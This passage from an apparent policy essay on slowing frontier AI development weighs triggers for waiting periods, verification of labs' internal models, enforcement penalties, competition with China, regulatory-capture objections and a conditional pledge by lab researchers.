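An agreement also needs a **trigger**, a rule for when labs must slow down. Amodei's waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but a lab could avoid it by improving in small steps. Suppose the rule applied only to a gain of at least five points over the previous release on Anthropic's capability index. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, and the next three frontier releases scored 174.6, 177.4 and 179.4. Each gain was under five points, so Anthropic could have gained 9.5 points without waiting. The rule should therefore compare each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

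A trigger could instead depend on a judgement that a model is safe, which would tie the delay to the danger more closely than a fixed wait does. But nobody can yet measure safety well enough to prevent disputes, and a lab under pressure has reason to interpret weak evidence in its own favour. Lifland's group prefers limits on research computing power for now, because an auditor can count chips more easily than assess an argument about what a model might do. A fixed wait is also easier to check, but it could end before anyone understood the new model.

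**Verification** would depend on people with access to the labs' internal work, because the most capable models are often ones the public doesn't know about. In November Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, well above anything it had released. To check that a lab had kept to a waiting period, evaluators would need to know when it finished training each model and which models its research teams were using. They could get much of this from the company's computer logs, but they would also need to speak freely to staff, because a lab could keep a project off the logs they saw. The terms that OpenAI gave its first embedded assessors would make this difficult.

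Without **enforcement**, the most careful labs would follow the rules and the others would overtake those labs. Amodei has written that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A law would also remove the antitrust risk of an agreed delay. But the penalty would have to be large. If a lab could gain $2 billion by using a new model during the waiting period and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would need to exceed $4 billion for cheating to lose money on average. California's current maximum fine for a frontier developer is $1 million. The power to block a training run could work better than a fine, because it would take away what the lab hoped to gain.

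### China and other developers outside the deal

If American labs slow down and Chinese ones don't, the American lead will shrink. Suppose the American labs are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half. Chinese developers who keep going at full speed will catch up in 18 months. The Americans will make nine months of progress in that time, so they will gain nine extra months for safety, the same length as their lead. Amodei accepts this limit, and says that slowing down by more than the lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

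The limit may be less strict than it looks. If Chinese developers partly rely on copying American models, they will slow down too when there is less to copy. Amodei also supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which could make the lead last longer. But such controls may make China less willing to cooperate, because it could see an offer to slow down together as another attempt to hold it back. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, Berkowitz saw no similar shift in China. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement to limit the pace of development.

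Kaplan's figures also make developers outside an agreement a bigger problem. If a frontier model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, more companies can afford to train one, and inspectors will find it harder to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre. An agreement among five large labs could work for a year or two, while only they have the methods. After that, it would have to cover anyone who could train such a model, or restrict who could buy enough chips.

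### Is pacing too weak?

Lifland objects to Amodei's plan mainly because he thinks it would not gain enough time. He thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

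Amodei's plan looks weak even by his own standard. He said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland's group expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay the most capable systems by five months at most. An agency could lengthen the wait, and the other measures might add to the delay, especially if the government used its power to block training. But the essay does not show how the measures together would produce even one extra year.

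If the United States paused and China kept going, the United States would lose some of its lead to a failed negotiation, and nobody yet has the tools to check that countries are following a global agreement. These problems are a good reason to start with a waiting period and evaluators, which labs can adopt now and which would give inspectors practice, but they don't rule out a longer delay. The case for a longer delay depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and neither side can prove its view on that.

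### Does pacing protect the companies that are ahead?

Sacks thinks Amodei's November plan is plainly regulatory capture. Risk assessments and audits have fixed costs, which a large lab with one family of models can afford but a small company with many custom models can't. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Dave Karpf reaches a similar conclusion about Amodei from a different starting point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning set the speed of the race.

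Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about cost. A better reply is that the rules could apply only to frontier companies, as Amodei's mostly do. Kaplan's findings make it harder to decide which companies those are. If lawmakers lower the computing threshold to cover models like Anthropic's, the law will also cover smaller developers unless it has a revenue threshold, as California's does. But a revenue threshold would exempt a new company with a very dangerous model and no customers.

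The kind of limit also affects whether pacing protects the leader. Under a common ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop while its rivals catch up. If every lab has to wait 60 days after each major model, they all slow down and the order stays much the same. Anthropic, whose models scored higher than OpenAI's on its own index in November, has proposed the wait, while OpenAI has proposed ceilings. The fit between each proposal and its company's position may be a coincidence, since the gap was small and both companies gave technical reasons, but it is still a good reason for someone else to choose the limit.

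Sacks's dare in September was a fair test, and Anthropic has partly met it. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have had no reason to delay its own model by six weeks. But the delay came just after a record share sale and had little effect on the speed of research. A longer delay would be much more convincing if outsiders could check it and it continued when a rival moved ahead.

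### What could researchers do without a law?

Lab staff could put more pressure on their employers than a letter does. VandeHei and Allen reported that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A lone researcher who refuses to work on the next model will probably lose influence and change nothing.

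A conditional pledge could reduce that problem. Researchers would promise not to work on any training run that broke a particular limit, but the promise would take effect only when, say, half the senior researchers at each leading lab had made it. Nobody would have to go first, and no lab would lose its staff while its rivals kept theirs. An independent organisation could hold the names in confidence until the pledge took effect.

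The pledge would need a limit that researchers inside a company could see being broken, such as a ban on starting a new model before the waiting period for the last one has ended. It would not bind developers in China, and a lab could try to replace the people who refused to work. If AI systems could do those people's work, the pledge would have no force.
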